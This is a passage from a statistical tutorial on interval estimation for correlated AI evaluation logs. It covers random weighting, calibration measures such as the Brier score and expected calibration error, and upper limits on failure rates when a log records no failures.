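With τ equal to the square root of the block length, random weighting was about as precise as measuring the wind on 19 random days in a year. The declines of the other two methods are also uncertain, because the records contain only six four-year periods and the standard errors reach 11 percentage points. Some of the apparent long memory may come from gradual change, since drifts and breaks can look similar. Removing a linear trend raised the other methods' results by up to 19 points and random weighting's by at most 3.

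### Dependence on the random draw

Two evaluators with the same log can reach different conclusions. One might keep 45 episodes that include one failure and report 2.2% ± 6.4 points. Another might keep 45 that include four failures and report 8.9% ± 6.4 points. Only the second would conclude that the failure rate is above 2%. An evaluator could also keep redrawing the weights until the result looks good.

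Hamadou and colleagues recommend reporting the seed, the number that determines the random draw, so that others can reproduce the interval. Readers still can't tell how many seeds the evaluator tried. Committing to a seed before collecting the data would solve that problem, but the interval would still depend on chance.

Averaging over many draws removes the noise that makes the interval valid. The average of B draws is equivalent to a single draw with a second moment of 1 + (τ − 1)/B. On the running log, an interval based on the average of 10 draws has a half-width of 2.2 points and 91% coverage. With 1,000 draws, the half-width is 0.98 points and coverage is 75%, almost the same as for the naive interval.

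Leung suggests a procedure by Song that combines the decisions from many draws instead of the estimates. The evaluator computes an interval from each draw, at a confidence level slightly above 95%, and keeps every possible failure rate that at least 95% of the intervals contain. With many draws, the outcome no longer depends on chance, but it depends heavily on how far the confidence level exceeds 95%. On the running log, 96% intervals give a half-width of about 1.2 points and 83% coverage, while 97.5% intervals give 1.9 points and 98%.

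A simpler solution is to keep the wide interval but center it on the plain mean, which gives 5% ± 6.4 points. Hamadou and colleagues prove that, in long logs with a finite long-run variance, this interval contains the true value at least as often as the randomized one. Its coverage is at least 95% whenever the design effect is no larger than τ, which is 45 here. An evaluator who wants a safe range has little reason to add the random draw, since it only lowers the coverage to exactly 95%.

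Centering on the plain mean also makes clear that choosing τ means choosing the interval's width. Leung considers a test that adds normal noise to the plain mean, but decides against it for practical use because its tuning constant directly sets the standard error. But Hamadou and colleagues show that their weights have the same effect as adding normal noise in large samples, and the two methods had about the same coverage in their simulations.

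An evaluator who knows an upper limit on the design effect does not need random weights and can instead multiply the naive interval's half-width by the square root of that limit. For a limit of 20, this gives a half-width of 4.3 points on the running log. Hamadou and colleagues' randomized interval for the same limit would have a half-width of 5.9 points, using τ = 19 and a doubled chi-squared critical value.

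### Randomized pivots

Other researchers use a single set of random weights to make the normal approximation to a pivot's distribution more accurate. A pivot is a standardized error, such as (ȳ − μ) divided by its standard error, whose distribution is approximately known. Csörgő, Nasari and Ould-Haye (2013), in *Randomized pivots for means of short and long memory linear processes*, weight each score by how far its count in an ordinary bootstrap resample is from the expected count of 1. They treat the weights as fixed and the data as random, so the standard error still depends on the correlation between scores. The evaluator therefore has to estimate autocovariances and, for long memory, the memory order.

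Nasari and Ould-Haye (2019), in *Confidence intervals with higher accuracy for short and long memory linear processes*, choose the weights to cancel the skewness of the weighted sum. They tested this on 200 skewed observations with a memory order of 0.4. Their intervals covered the mean 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the unweighted version and 82% for a block bootstrap, but were 31% longer than the unweighted intervals. If the errors are roughly normal, lengthening the unweighted intervals by 31% would raise their coverage to about 95%, so the improvement may have little to do with skewness.

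### Why the correlation cannot always be measured

Kojevnikov and Song (2021) prove in *Some Impossibility Results for Inference With Cluster Dependence with Large Clusters* that no method can reliably estimate the long-run variance without assumptions about the correlation, even with unlimited data.

Their proof uses a hidden disturbance that shifts all scores by the same small amount. If it gives every pair among 2,000 scores a correlation of 1/2,000, the variance of the mean doubles. But the shifted log looks just like a log of independent scores with a slightly different mean, so no test on the log can reliably detect the disturbance. Block methods avoid this problem by requiring correlation to fade with time, while large-variance weighting doesn't estimate the long-run variance at all. With τ = 45, a design effect of 2 makes the true variance only about 2% larger than the variance used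 for the interval.

Kojevnikov and Song also conclude that tests of the mean cannot be reliable if the correlation is completely unknown and the long-run variance has no upper limit. Leung's results are consistent with this because Leung assumes the plain mean's error shrinks like 1/√n. Hamadou and colleagues' condition on τ likewise limits how strong the correlation can be.

An evaluator with at least two independent logs can instead apply a t-test to their averages without knowing the correlation within each log, provided that the averages are approximately normal. The critical value falls from 12.7 with two logs to 2.8 with five. If the running log consisted of five independent logs of 400 episodes each, the half-width would be about 2.2 points on average, roughly a third of the 6.4 points from large-variance weighting.

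## Intervals for calibration measures

Several calibration measures are plain averages, so block weights work for them as they do for a failure rate. Expected calibration error, the most widely used measure, is not an average, and its bootstrap intervals are inaccurate when the system is well calibrated.

### Five measures on eight episodes

Suppose an agent attempts eight coding tasks. Before each one, it states its chance of success and a range of minutes that should contain the actual duration with 90% probability.

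| Episode | Stated p_t | Success y_t | Residual y_t − p_t | Squared residual | Stated 90% range | Actual minutes | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5–20 | 12 | yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 10–30 | 35 | no |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 8–25 | 41 | no |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 5–15 | 9 | yes |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 20–60 | 33 | yes |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 15–45 | 28 | yes |
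| 7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 20–50 | 22 | yes |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 10–40 | 38 | yes |

The mean calibration residual is −0.4/8, or −0.05. On average, the agent overstated its chance of success by 5 percentage points.

The Brier score, which Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) call the best known score for probability forecasts, is the average squared residual. Here it is 2.76/8 = 0.345. A perfect score is 0, and an agent that always forecast 50% would have scored 0.25, so these forecasts were worse than uninformative ones. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely successes from unlikely ones.

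A reliability curve sorts episodes into bins by stated probability and plots the share of successes in each bin against the average stated probability. In episodes 1 to 4, the agent stated 85% on average and succeeded 50% of the time. In episodes 5 to 8, it stated 25% on average and again succeeded 50% of the time. Its probabilities were too extreme in both directions. The mean residual does not show this because the two gaps, −35 and +25 points, nearly cancel.

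Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation by averaging the absolute gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the episodes. This gives 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 25 = 30 points.

The last measure concerns the ranges of minutes. Six of the eight contained the actual duration, a hit rate of 75% instead of 90%. For models that forecast time series, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) considers the signed gap between these two rates together with the width of the ranges. Too many misses combined with narrow ranges indicate overconfidence. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) averages absolute gaps over several stated levels, both for each forecast distance separately and with the distances pooled. Pooling lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the mean residual.

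### Which measures are smooth

The theorem on dependent random weighting covers smooth functions of means with a nonzero gradient. The measures compare with that condition as follows:

| Measure | Form | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean residual | Mean of y_t − p_t | Yes |
| Brier score | Mean of (y_t − p_t)² | Yes |
| Hit rate | Mean of hits (0 or 1) | Yes |
| One point on a reliability curve | Mean of successes in the bin divided by the bin's share of episodes | Yes, with fixed bins that are not nearly empty |
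| ECE | Sum over bins of absolute values of means | Only if every bin has a true gap |
| Squared calibration error | Weighted sum of squared gaps | Only if at least one bin has a true gap |

An absolute value has a corner at zero, so it has no gradient there. A squared gap is smooth, but its gradient is zero when the gap is zero. The last two measures therefore fail the condition when the system is perfectly calibrated, and ECE fails it if even one of its bins is calibrated.

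The theorem also requires correlation to fade with time, which here means the correlation between the averaged terms, such as the residuals.

### The martingale argument

Let p_t be the true probability that y_t = 1, given everything known before episode t, including all earlier outcomes. Write e_t for the residual y_t − p_t, and take any earlier episode s. By the time the system states p_t, the earlier residual e_s is already part of what it knows. Whatever value e_s took, the average of e_t is still zero, so the average of their product is zero too:

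E[e_s e_t] = E[e_s × E(e_t | everything known before t)] = E[e_s × 0] = 0

Statisticians call a series with this property a martingale difference sequence. The argument holds however the outcomes depend on one another. It explains why, in the running log, the calibrated system that raises its forecast after each failure has uncorrelated residuals.

The argument depends on the system learning each outcome before its next forecast. Suppose instead that outcomes arrive L episodes later, perhaps because a user rates the work the next day. The same proof works for residuals at least L episodes apart, but closer ones can be correlated. If the running log's system uses the newest outcome it has and makes the best possible forecast from it, its residuals behave as follows:

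| Newest known outcome | Lag-one autocorrelation of residuals | Design effect | 95% half-width of mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 episode back | 0 | 1 | 0.83 points |
| 2 episodes back | 0.40 | 1.8 | 1.24 points |
| 5 episodes back | 0.50 | 2.8 | 1.60 points |
| None | 0.50 | 3 | 1.65 points |

Running episodes in parallel also delays outcomes. If an evaluator launches 20 episodes at once, none of the 20 forecasts can use the outcomes of the other episodes. Residuals may then be correlated within a batch but are uncorrelated across batches, provided each batch finishes before the next starts. Using one block per batch captures all of this correlation.

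Many language-model agents do not meet the condition because they start each episode with no record of earlier outcomes. In the study by Suvarna and colleagues, for example, the models received only the task description. Such an agent can still be calibrated, but if a server outage makes ten tasks in a row fail, the agent has no information about the outage, and all ten residuals are likely to be negative. An evaluator should therefore assume uncorrelated residuals only for a system that receives past outcomes and uses them well.

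Some agents restate their probability at every step of an episode. These forecasts share one outcome, so an agent that says 60% ten times produces ten identical residuals, and the ten rows count as one observation. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) shows that calibration of such a sequence is equivalent to a martingale property, and proposes a test based on it. For a single probability, this means the revisions from one step to the next must average zero, whatever the agent said before. An agent whose probability usually starts at 80% and drifts down to 50% is not calibrated, and the evaluator can see this from the revisions without waiting for the outcome.

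### Testing perfect calibration and measuring miscalibration

Under perfect calibration given all past outcomes, the evaluator knows the variance of the residuals as well as their correlation. A residual with stated probability p_t has variance p_t(1 − p_t), so for n episodes

standard error of the mean residual = √(Σ p_t(1 − p_t)) / n

This formula does not require a block length or an estimate of the autocorrelation. It is suitable only for testing whether the system is perfectly calibrated, because a miscalibrated system's residuals contain a predictable part that can be correlated over time.

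Suppose a third system in the running log reacts too weakly to failures. It states a 1% chance of failure after a clean episode, when the true chance is 2.5%, and 20% after a failure, when the true chance is 52.5%. On average, it understates the chance of failure by 3.05 points. Its residuals have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.33 and a design effect of 2.3, because its largest errors come during bursts. The three possible half-widths for 2,000 episodes are very different:

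| Calculation | 95% half-width |
|---|---|
| Test of perfect calibration, from the stated probabilities | 0.58 points |
| Interval for the mean residual, ignoring correlation | 0.88 points |
| Interval for the mean residual, with the long-run variance | 1.34 points |

A mean residual of 3.05 points is far outside ±0.58, so the test rejects perfect calibration. The correct interval for the miscalibration is 3.05 ± 1.34, not 3.05 ± 0.58, because the 0.58 is calculated assuming perfect calibration. The version of this interval that ignores correlation would contain the true value only about 80% of the time.

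The test can also reject a system whose stated probabilities are right on average. It rejects the system that always states 5% in about 26% of logs, instead of 5%, because that system's residuals are correlated. A rejection therefore means either that the stated probabilities are wrong on average or that the system failed to use relevant information from past outcomes. An evaluator who cares only about whether the probabilities are right on average should use block weights for the test as well.

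### The Brier score stays autocorrelated

The martingale argument does not extend to squared residuals. When a calibrated system states p_t, its squared residual averages p_t(1 − p_t), which is 0.024 for a forecast of 2.5% and 0.249 for one of 52.5%. Hard-to-predict episodes come in bursts in the running log, so high squared residuals do too. For the calibrated system that uses the last outcome, the squared residuals have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.26, which halves with each additional lag, so the design effect is 2.0. The Brier score is 0.036 with a 95% half-width of 0.0095. The naive half-width of 0.0067 gives about 83% coverage.

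Weather forecasters have studied this problem for longer than AI evaluators. Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, describe a correction that Wilks proposed in 2010 for forecasts of events such as rain. It has the form

effective sample size = n × (variance under independence / variance with correlation)

Wilks calculated the ratio's numerator from a formula and obtained its denominator by simulating correlated forecasts and outcomes. He then fitted the ratio as a function of the parameters of his model, which relates the stated probabilities to the observed frequencies. The correction is convenient when forecasts follow this model, but those in an agent's log may not. Dividing n by a design effect estimated from the squared residuals gives the same correction without the model.

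Jarman and Smith's own examples concern forecasts of continuous quantities, scored by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In one, successive outcomes have a correlation of 0.9. A forecast that always states the long-run distribution has scores with a correlation of 0.81, while one that uses the last outcome has uncorrelated scores. The latter result differs from the running log because the uncertainty in this example is the same at every step, so there are no hard and easy periods. In another example, the outcomes have no autocorrelation, yet the scores have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.52. The evaluator has to check the scores themselves, because correlation in the outcomes does not show whether the scores are correlated.

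The shortcut formula (1 + r)/(1 − r), where r is the lag-one autocorrelation, is unreliable here. For the Brier score, r is 0.26 and the formula gives a design effect of 1.7 instead of 2.0, because the later autocorrelations fade more slowly than the formula assumes.

Jarman and Smith suggest cutting the score series into equal stretches and comparing the variance of the stretch averages before and after shuffling the scores. In one of their illustrations, eight stretches of 16 scores gave a variance of 0.15 in the original order and 0.05 after shuffling, which suggests a design effect of about 3. With only eight stretches, this ratio is very noisy. It is also too low if the stretches are short compared with how long the correlation lasts, a limitation that block weights share.

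Lahiri and Yang (2016), in *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation*, derive variances for the Brier score and the Brier skill score that allow for weak correlation of a general form, and apply them to economic forecasts. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to that of a reference forecast. Lahiri and Yang conclude that the usual variances are "too conservative to account for the sampling variability". Statisticians normally call a variance conservative when it is too large, but here the more plausible meaning is "too small", because such a variance would fail to account for the sampling variability. Positive autocorrelation also makes the usual variance too small, as in the running log.

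### Rank histograms and delayed outcomes

A system can also express uncertainty by producing several possible values, for instance seven guesses at how many minutes a task will take. If the actual duration behaves like an eighth guess from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the eight ranks from shortest to longest. A rank histogram counts how often the actual duration takes each rank across tasks. A U shape indicates that the guesses are too close together, and a slope indicates that they are too high or too low on average.

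Pearson's chi-square test is the usual way to check whether the histogram is flat, but it assumes independent ranks. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the Reliability of Ensemble Forecasting Systems under Serial Dependence*, shows when this assumption holds. For a calibrated system, every rank has probability 1/8 whatever the forecaster knew at the time. If the forecaster knew all earlier ranks, the new rank is independent of them, and Pearson's test is valid. If outcomes arrive L steps after the forecast, only ranks up to L − 1 steps apart can depend on one another.

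Because of this cutoff, Bröcker only needs to estimate the covariances between ranks at lags 1 to L − 1. He adds them to the covariances that independent ranks would have and uses the total to standardize the histogram. The result again follows a chi-square distribution in long series. The method requires the ranks to be stationary and ergodic, but the evaluator does not have to choose a block length, because the delay determines the largest lag at which ranks can be correlated.

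In Bröcker's main example, the forecasts are calibrated by construction and outcomes arrive ten steps later. With 100 forecasts, Pearson's test gave a p-value of 0.0019 and would have wrongly rejected calibration. The test corrected for correlation gave 0.72. A long delay allows correlation but doesn't guarantee it. In a fluid simulation with a delay of 20 steps, the correction mattered much less, and the p-values were 0.27 without it and 0.33 with it.

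The same reasoning applies to the hit rate. If a system has access to all past outcomes and its 90% ranges are correct given those outcomes, each range has a 90% chance of containing the next outcome regardless of earlier hits. The hits are therefore independent, and 2,000 forecasts give an interval with a half-width of 1.3 percentage points. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) also proposes calibration tests that remain valid under serial dependence, but only for forecasts one step ahead.

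### Why ECE fails near zero

Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated, and 2,000 independent episodes fall into ten equal bins with stated probabilities near 0.5. Each bin has 200 episodes, so the gap between its stated probability and observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages about 0.8 standard deviations. The ECE therefore averages about 2.8 points, although its true value is zero.

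For m equal bins, a design effect D within each bin and stated probabilities near p, the general formula is

average ECE of a calibrated system ≈ 0.8 × √(m × D × p(1 − p)/n)

More bins and stronger correlation both raise the average. It is 3.5 points with 15 bins, a common choice, and 4.9 points with ten bins and a design effect of 3. Two equally well calibrated systems could differ by two points only because one log has more bursts.

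Bootstrapping adds the noise a second time. In each resample, a bin's gap is its observed gap, which already consists of noise, plus new noise of about the same size. This doubles the variance and multiplies the average ECE by √2:

| Within-bin design effect | True ECE | Average observed ECE | Average ECE after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 0 | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |

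The second row assumes block weights that capture all the correlation. Because these weights reproduce the noise correctly, they push the ECE up further. In the first row, a typical 95% percentile interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.7 points. It can't contain the true value of zero, because every reweighted ECE is positive. Collecting more episodes moves the interval closer to zero, but the interval never includes it.

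*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* computes the average absolute gap in hit rates, which has the same upward bias, unlike the signed gap.

An evaluator can still use ECE to test whether a system is perfectly calibrated. The evaluator keeps the stated probabilities p_t, draws new outcomes that equal 1 with probability p_t, computes the ECE, and repeats this many times. An observed ECE above the 95th percentile of the simulated values is evidence against perfect calibration. In long logs, the martingale argument justifies drawing the outcomes independently if the system knew all earlier outcomes when it stated each probability. For a system that ignores earlier outcomes, the simulated values are too low and the test rejects too often.

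### An interval for the squared error

Squared gaps are also biased upward, but the evaluator can remove this bias. The plain estimate of the squared calibration error, which weather forecasters call the reliability component of the Brier score, is the weighted average of the squared gaps. In the table of eight episodes, it is 0.5 × 0.35² + 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.0925. The bias arises because squaring a bin's gap multiplies each residual by itself as well as by the others, and the residuals' own squares are positive even for a calibrated system.

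Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, leave those products out. For a single stated probability per episode, with n_b episodes in bin b, their estimate is

T = (1/n) × Σ_b [1/(n_b − 1)] × Σ e_i e_j, where the inner sum runs over all pairs i ≠ j in bin b

For the eight episodes, T is 0.0083. Its square root is 9 percentage points, compared with 30 for the plain estimate. With four episodes per bin, we would expect most of the apparent miscalibration by chance alone.

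The distribution of T has a different shape when the true calibration error is zero. The square of an ordinary mean behaves similarly. If the mean has a nonzero true value θ and an error of order 1/√n, the error of its square is about 2θ times the error of the mean, so it is roughly normal and also of order 1/√n. If θ is zero, the square is just the squared error, which is of order 1/n. T likewise fluctuates much less for a calibrated system than for a miscalibrated one, so one formula cannot work for both.

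Sun and colleagues combine the two cases. Let T⁺ be T or zero, whichever is larger, and let SE be the standard error of T for a miscalibrated system. The upper end of their 95% interval is T⁺ + 1.96 SE. The lower end depends on T⁺:

- If T⁺ is at least 3.92 SE, the lower end is T⁺ − 1.96 SE.
- If T⁺ is between 3.29 and 3.92 SE, it is T⁺/2.
- If T⁺ is below 3.29 SE, it is T⁺ − 1.645 SE or zero, whichever is larger.

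Under a separate rule, the interval includes zero if T⁺ is less than 1.645 times the standard deviation that T would have for a calibrated system. This standard deviation is approximately √(2 × Σ_b [p_b(1 − p_b)]²)/n, where p_b is the typical stated probability in bin b. In the example with 2,000 episodes and ten bins near 0.5, the limit on T⁺ is 0.00092, so the interval includes zero as long as the square root of T is below about 3.0 percentage points. Taking square roots of both ends converts the interval to the scale of percentage points.

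In simulations with 100 observations, these intervals had about the intended coverage, while bootstrap intervals contained the true value far too rarely when the calibration error was small. Two other general methods, one based on small subsamples and one on splitting the data, had adequate coverage but gave longer intervals. The choice of method changed the conclusion for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, whose estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval, 3.0% to 11.3%, excludes zero and so suggests miscalibration, while Sun and colleagues' interval, 0 to 8.3%, includes zero. The estimate is near the lower end of the bootstrap interval, as we would expect if resampling increases the estimated error.

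The proofs assume that pairs of prediction and outcome are independent. Correlation invalidates the bias correction because T omits each squared residual but keeps the products of neighboring residuals, which are positive on average when failures come in bursts. With ten bins near 0.5 and a within-bin design effect of 3, T averages 0.0025 for a calibrated system, equivalent to an error of 5 percentage points. The rule for zero would then exclude zero in about 83% of logs. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives variances for the reliability component but also assumes independence over time.

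The evaluator can remove most of this bias by averaging e_i e_j within each bin only over pairs more than L episodes apart, where L is long enough for the correlation to fade. The limit for including zero must also grow, because correlated residuals make T noisier. With a design effect of 3 in every bin, the limit triples to 0.0028, which corresponds to an error of 5.3 points. A smaller miscalibration would be hard to detect in a log of this length.

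### A procedure for correlated logs

For most purposes, the evaluator can avoid these difficulties by relying on smooth measures:

1. Keep each stated probability together with its outcome, in time order, and record when the outcome became known. Leave out episodes whose outcome is missing instead of counting them as failures or misses.
2. Compute the terms that each measure averages, such as residuals and squared residuals. Choose a block length from each of these series and use the longest.
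3. Draw one random weight per block and apply it to whole pairs (p_t, y_t). Weighting only the outcomes would separate them from the forecasts they belong to.
4. Recompute all measures with the same weights, repeat, and take percentiles for the mean residual, the Brier score, the hit rate and each point on the reliability curve.

The mean residual can miss probabilities that are too extreme in both directions. The average of (y_t − p_t)(p_t − 0.5) is a smooth measure that detects them. It is zero on average for a calibrated system and negative if the stated probabilities are too far from 50%. For the eight episodes it is −0.095. Because this measure is a mean, block weights give a valid interval for it even when its true value is zero, which they do not do for ECE.

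For the system that reacts too weakly to failures, blocks of 20 give an interval for the mean residual with a half-width of about 1.3 points, close to the correct 1.34. The reliability curve shows that failures happen 52.5% of the time when the system's predicted probability of failure is 20%. The interval for that failure rate has a half-width of about 10 points because only about 100 episodes fall into the bin.

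When comparing two systems on the same episodes, the evaluator should apply the same weights to both and compute the difference in each round. The system that always predicts 5% has a Brier score of 0.0475 on the running log, 0.0119 worse than the one that uses the last outcome. With shared weights, the interval for this difference has a half-width of about 0.007, so the log is enough to tell the two systems apart. Separate weights for each system would widen the half-width to about 0.018, and the difference would appear inconclusive. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes its comparisons this way, jointly resampling blocks of 20 points for two methods of producing prediction intervals, and warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow if the dependence lasts longer than 20 points.

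If the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about new users, the right unit is the user, not the block of time. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) shows this for the accuracy of programs that classify sensor recordings. When the question concerned new people, tests with an intended false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 72% if they assumed independence and 66% if they corrected only for correlation within each recording session. Treating each person as one observation lowered the rate to 5.5%. The equivalent for calibration on a log with many users is to give each user one weight and apply it to all of that user's pairs.

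## Rare failures and logs with none

Block weights can be used to estimate the uncertainty of a failure rate only if failures occur in several blocks. If a log contains no failures, every random-weighting method produces an interval from 0% to 0%. The evaluator can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit depends on how failures would cluster, and a log without failures contains almost no information about clustering.

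### Why the interval collapses

The reweighted failure rate is Σ w_t y_t. If every y_t is 0, the sum is 0 for any weights, whether independent, shared within blocks or correlated over time. Large-variance weighting fails too, because it calculates the interval's width from the variance of the scores, which is also 0, and studentizing would divide zero by zero.

The same problem can affect calibration residuals. Suppose a system states a 0.1% chance of failure before each of 2,000 independent episodes, and none fails. A perfectly calibrated system would get this result 13.5% of the time. But every residual is −0.1 percentage points, so the interval for their mean is the single point −0.1, which excludes zero and wrongly rules out calibration.

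The interval is also unreliable when all the failures are in one or two blocks. Suppose 2,000 episodes are divided into 100 blocks, and the only failures are a burst of four in one block. The failure share is 0.2%, and exponential block weights give an interval from 0.005% to 0.73%. If we instead treat the number of bursts as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare independent events, the exact upper end is 1.1%.

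The next table shows coverage for bursts of equal size that start independently and fall in separate blocks:

| Expected bursts per log | Logs with no failures | Coverage of the block-weighted 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 2 | 14% | 85% |
| 3 | 5% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 89% |

When four bursts are expected, coverage falls again because the interval is too low in logs with one burst as well as in clean logs. The running log has about 48 bursts, so it does not have this problem.

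### The exact limit for independent episodes

If episodes are independent and each fails with probability p, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this probability is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 2,000 independent episodes contain no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.15%. This limit comes from the one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. The two-sided interval has an upper end of 0.18%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires 29 trials without a failure for an upper limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

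Medical researchers use the approximation 3/n, called the rule of three, when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that an exact formula, unlike this rule, works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after 2,000 episodes with no failures is 0.23%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before they interpret a count of zero. The same advice applies to AI logs with no recorded failures. If a monitor catches only 60% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.15% to 0.25%.

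### Dividing by a design effect

A heuristic correction for correlation is to replace n with the effective sample size. With a design effect of 3, the 2,000 episodes count as 667, and the upper limit becomes 0.45%. The correction is not exact because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the limit depends on the probability of seeing no failures.

Suppose failures in the running log became much rarer but kept the same autocorrelation. The chance of a failure right after a clean episode would then be half the overall failure rate p, so the probability of a clean log would be about (1 − p/2)^2,000. At a failure rate of 0.15%, this is 22%, compared with 5% if episodes were independent. It falls to 5% at a failure rate of 0.30%, so 0.30% is the correct upper limit for this chain.

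The correct limit is lower than 0.45% because the chance of seeing no failures depends only on how often bursts start. Bursts contain two failures on average, so the correct limit is twice the limit for independent episodes, not three times. For rare bursts that start independently, the design effect is never smaller than the average burst length, so dividing the number of episodes by the correct design effect gives a conservative limit.

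The evaluator can't estimate the design effect from a log with no failures, because its variance and all its autocovariances are zero. Taking a value from another log is risky. The agent missions discussed earlier had design effects of at most 1.15, but another system may fail in longer bursts.

Taking the design effect from a more informative score, such as a severity rating, is also risky. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that the correlation between scores can differ from the correlation between indicators of whether those scores cross a threshold. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, a model's scores for questions on the same paragraph had a correlation of about zero, but indicators of whether each score was in the top 10% had a correlation of 0.064. In a set of documents, about 1,000 rows were equivalent to 217 independent observations for estimating the median, but 621 for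 estimating the 95th percentile.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also calls the substitution a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each cluster's failure rate from a beta distribution. For 100 sessions of 20 episodes with a design effect of 3, this model gives an upper limit of 0.28%, but the evaluator still has to supply the correlation.

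### Counting whole trajectories

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, tested what dependence does to a guarantee based on the binomial formula. Their method helps developers choose between language models by certifying a floor for each model's scores. If the certificate is correct, at most 10% of the model's scores lie below the floor. The dependence test used a simpler version of the method on simulated robot-control tasks. It measured how often all the floors were correct, with a target of 95%:

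| What counts as one unit | Correlation between successive units | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent whole trajectories | 0 | 95.7% |
| Independent blocks | 0 | 95.1% |
| Sequential chunks | 0.3 | 91.8% |
| Sequential chunks | 0.6 | 83.9% |

The lag-one correlation within units was 0.6 in all four cases, so it did not cause the loss of coverage. Shihab and colleagues therefore count each trajectory, a complete run, as one unit with one score. The steps within a trajectory can depend on one another in any way, but the trajectories must be independent. Shihab and colleagues also warn against putting an estimated effective sample size into the exact formula.

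Although these results concern a score quantile, the same rule works for the failure rate in a log with no failures. If the 2,000 episodes form 100 independent sessions of 20, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 3.0% on the share of sessions that contain a failure. Without further assumptions, the limit for episodes is also 3.0%, because all 20 episodes in a failing session might fail. If failing sessions contain two failures on average, the limit for episodes is 0.30%.

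### Bayesian models for small samples

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* compares several intervals on simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Normal-theory and bootstrap intervals contained the true success rate too rarely. Even with 100 independent questions, the normal 95% interval had only 92.5% coverage. The Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary. Two other methods had close to the intended coverage at every size:

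- **Wilson interval:** This uses the normal approximation but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate, so its width is not zero when every answer is right.
- **Bayesian binomial model:** This treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible beforehand. After k failures in n episodes, the failure rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k.

The comparison favors the Bayesian model because the simulation drew the true rates from the model's own prior. When the simulation drew them from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples.

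When questions came in clusters, both ordinary and clustered standard errors had poor coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that allowed success rates to differ between clusters had the right coverage throughout. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that a non-Bayesian method can also work. With 20 people who each wrote roughly 30 texts, an interval adjusted for both clustering and the small number of people had 94.7% coverage. But this adjustment requires an estimate of the correlation, which can't be calculated from a log with no failures.

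The clustered Bayesian model can be used on a log with no failures because its prior provides the missing information. For 100 failure-free sessions of 20 episodes each, it gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.7% on the failure rate. The limit is this high because the prior mean for the correlation within clusters is about 0.6, and a log with no failures provides little evidence against that value.

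The Bayesian bootstrap has no such prior, so after a clean log it gives failure a probability of zero. After 2,000 clean episodes, the Bayesian binomial model gives the failure rate a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 2,001. The Bayesian bootstrap would produce the same distribution if the evaluator added two invented episodes to the log, one failed and one clean.

Anglin proposes adding invented observations to the ordinary bootstrap in this way, and finds that doing so brings coverage to about 95% or higher for independent data. For clustered data, Anglin adds an invented person with one success and one failure. The equivalent for block weights is an invented block with one clean episode and one failure. With 100 clean blocks of 20 episodes, this gives an upper limit of about 0.19% however long bursts of failures would be, so it does not correct for correlation. An invented block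 with more failures would give a higher limit.

### What a developer can claim

The upper limits for 2,000 clean episodes depend heavily on what the developer assumes:

| Assumption | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Independent episodes | 0.15% |
| 100 sessions, beta-binomial model with a design effect of 3 | 0.28% |
| Running log's autocorrelation | 0.30% |
| Effective sample size of 667 | 0.45% |
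| 100 sessions, clustered Bayesian model | 1.7% |
| 100 independent sessions, any correlation within them | 3.0% |
| One run in which all episodes might fail together | 95% |

A developer should therefore report the assumption with the limit. The report could say, for example, "At 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of episodes fail under the test conditions, if failures come in independent bursts averaging no more than two." "The system does not fail" would be too strong. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on a test of 520 independent prompts.

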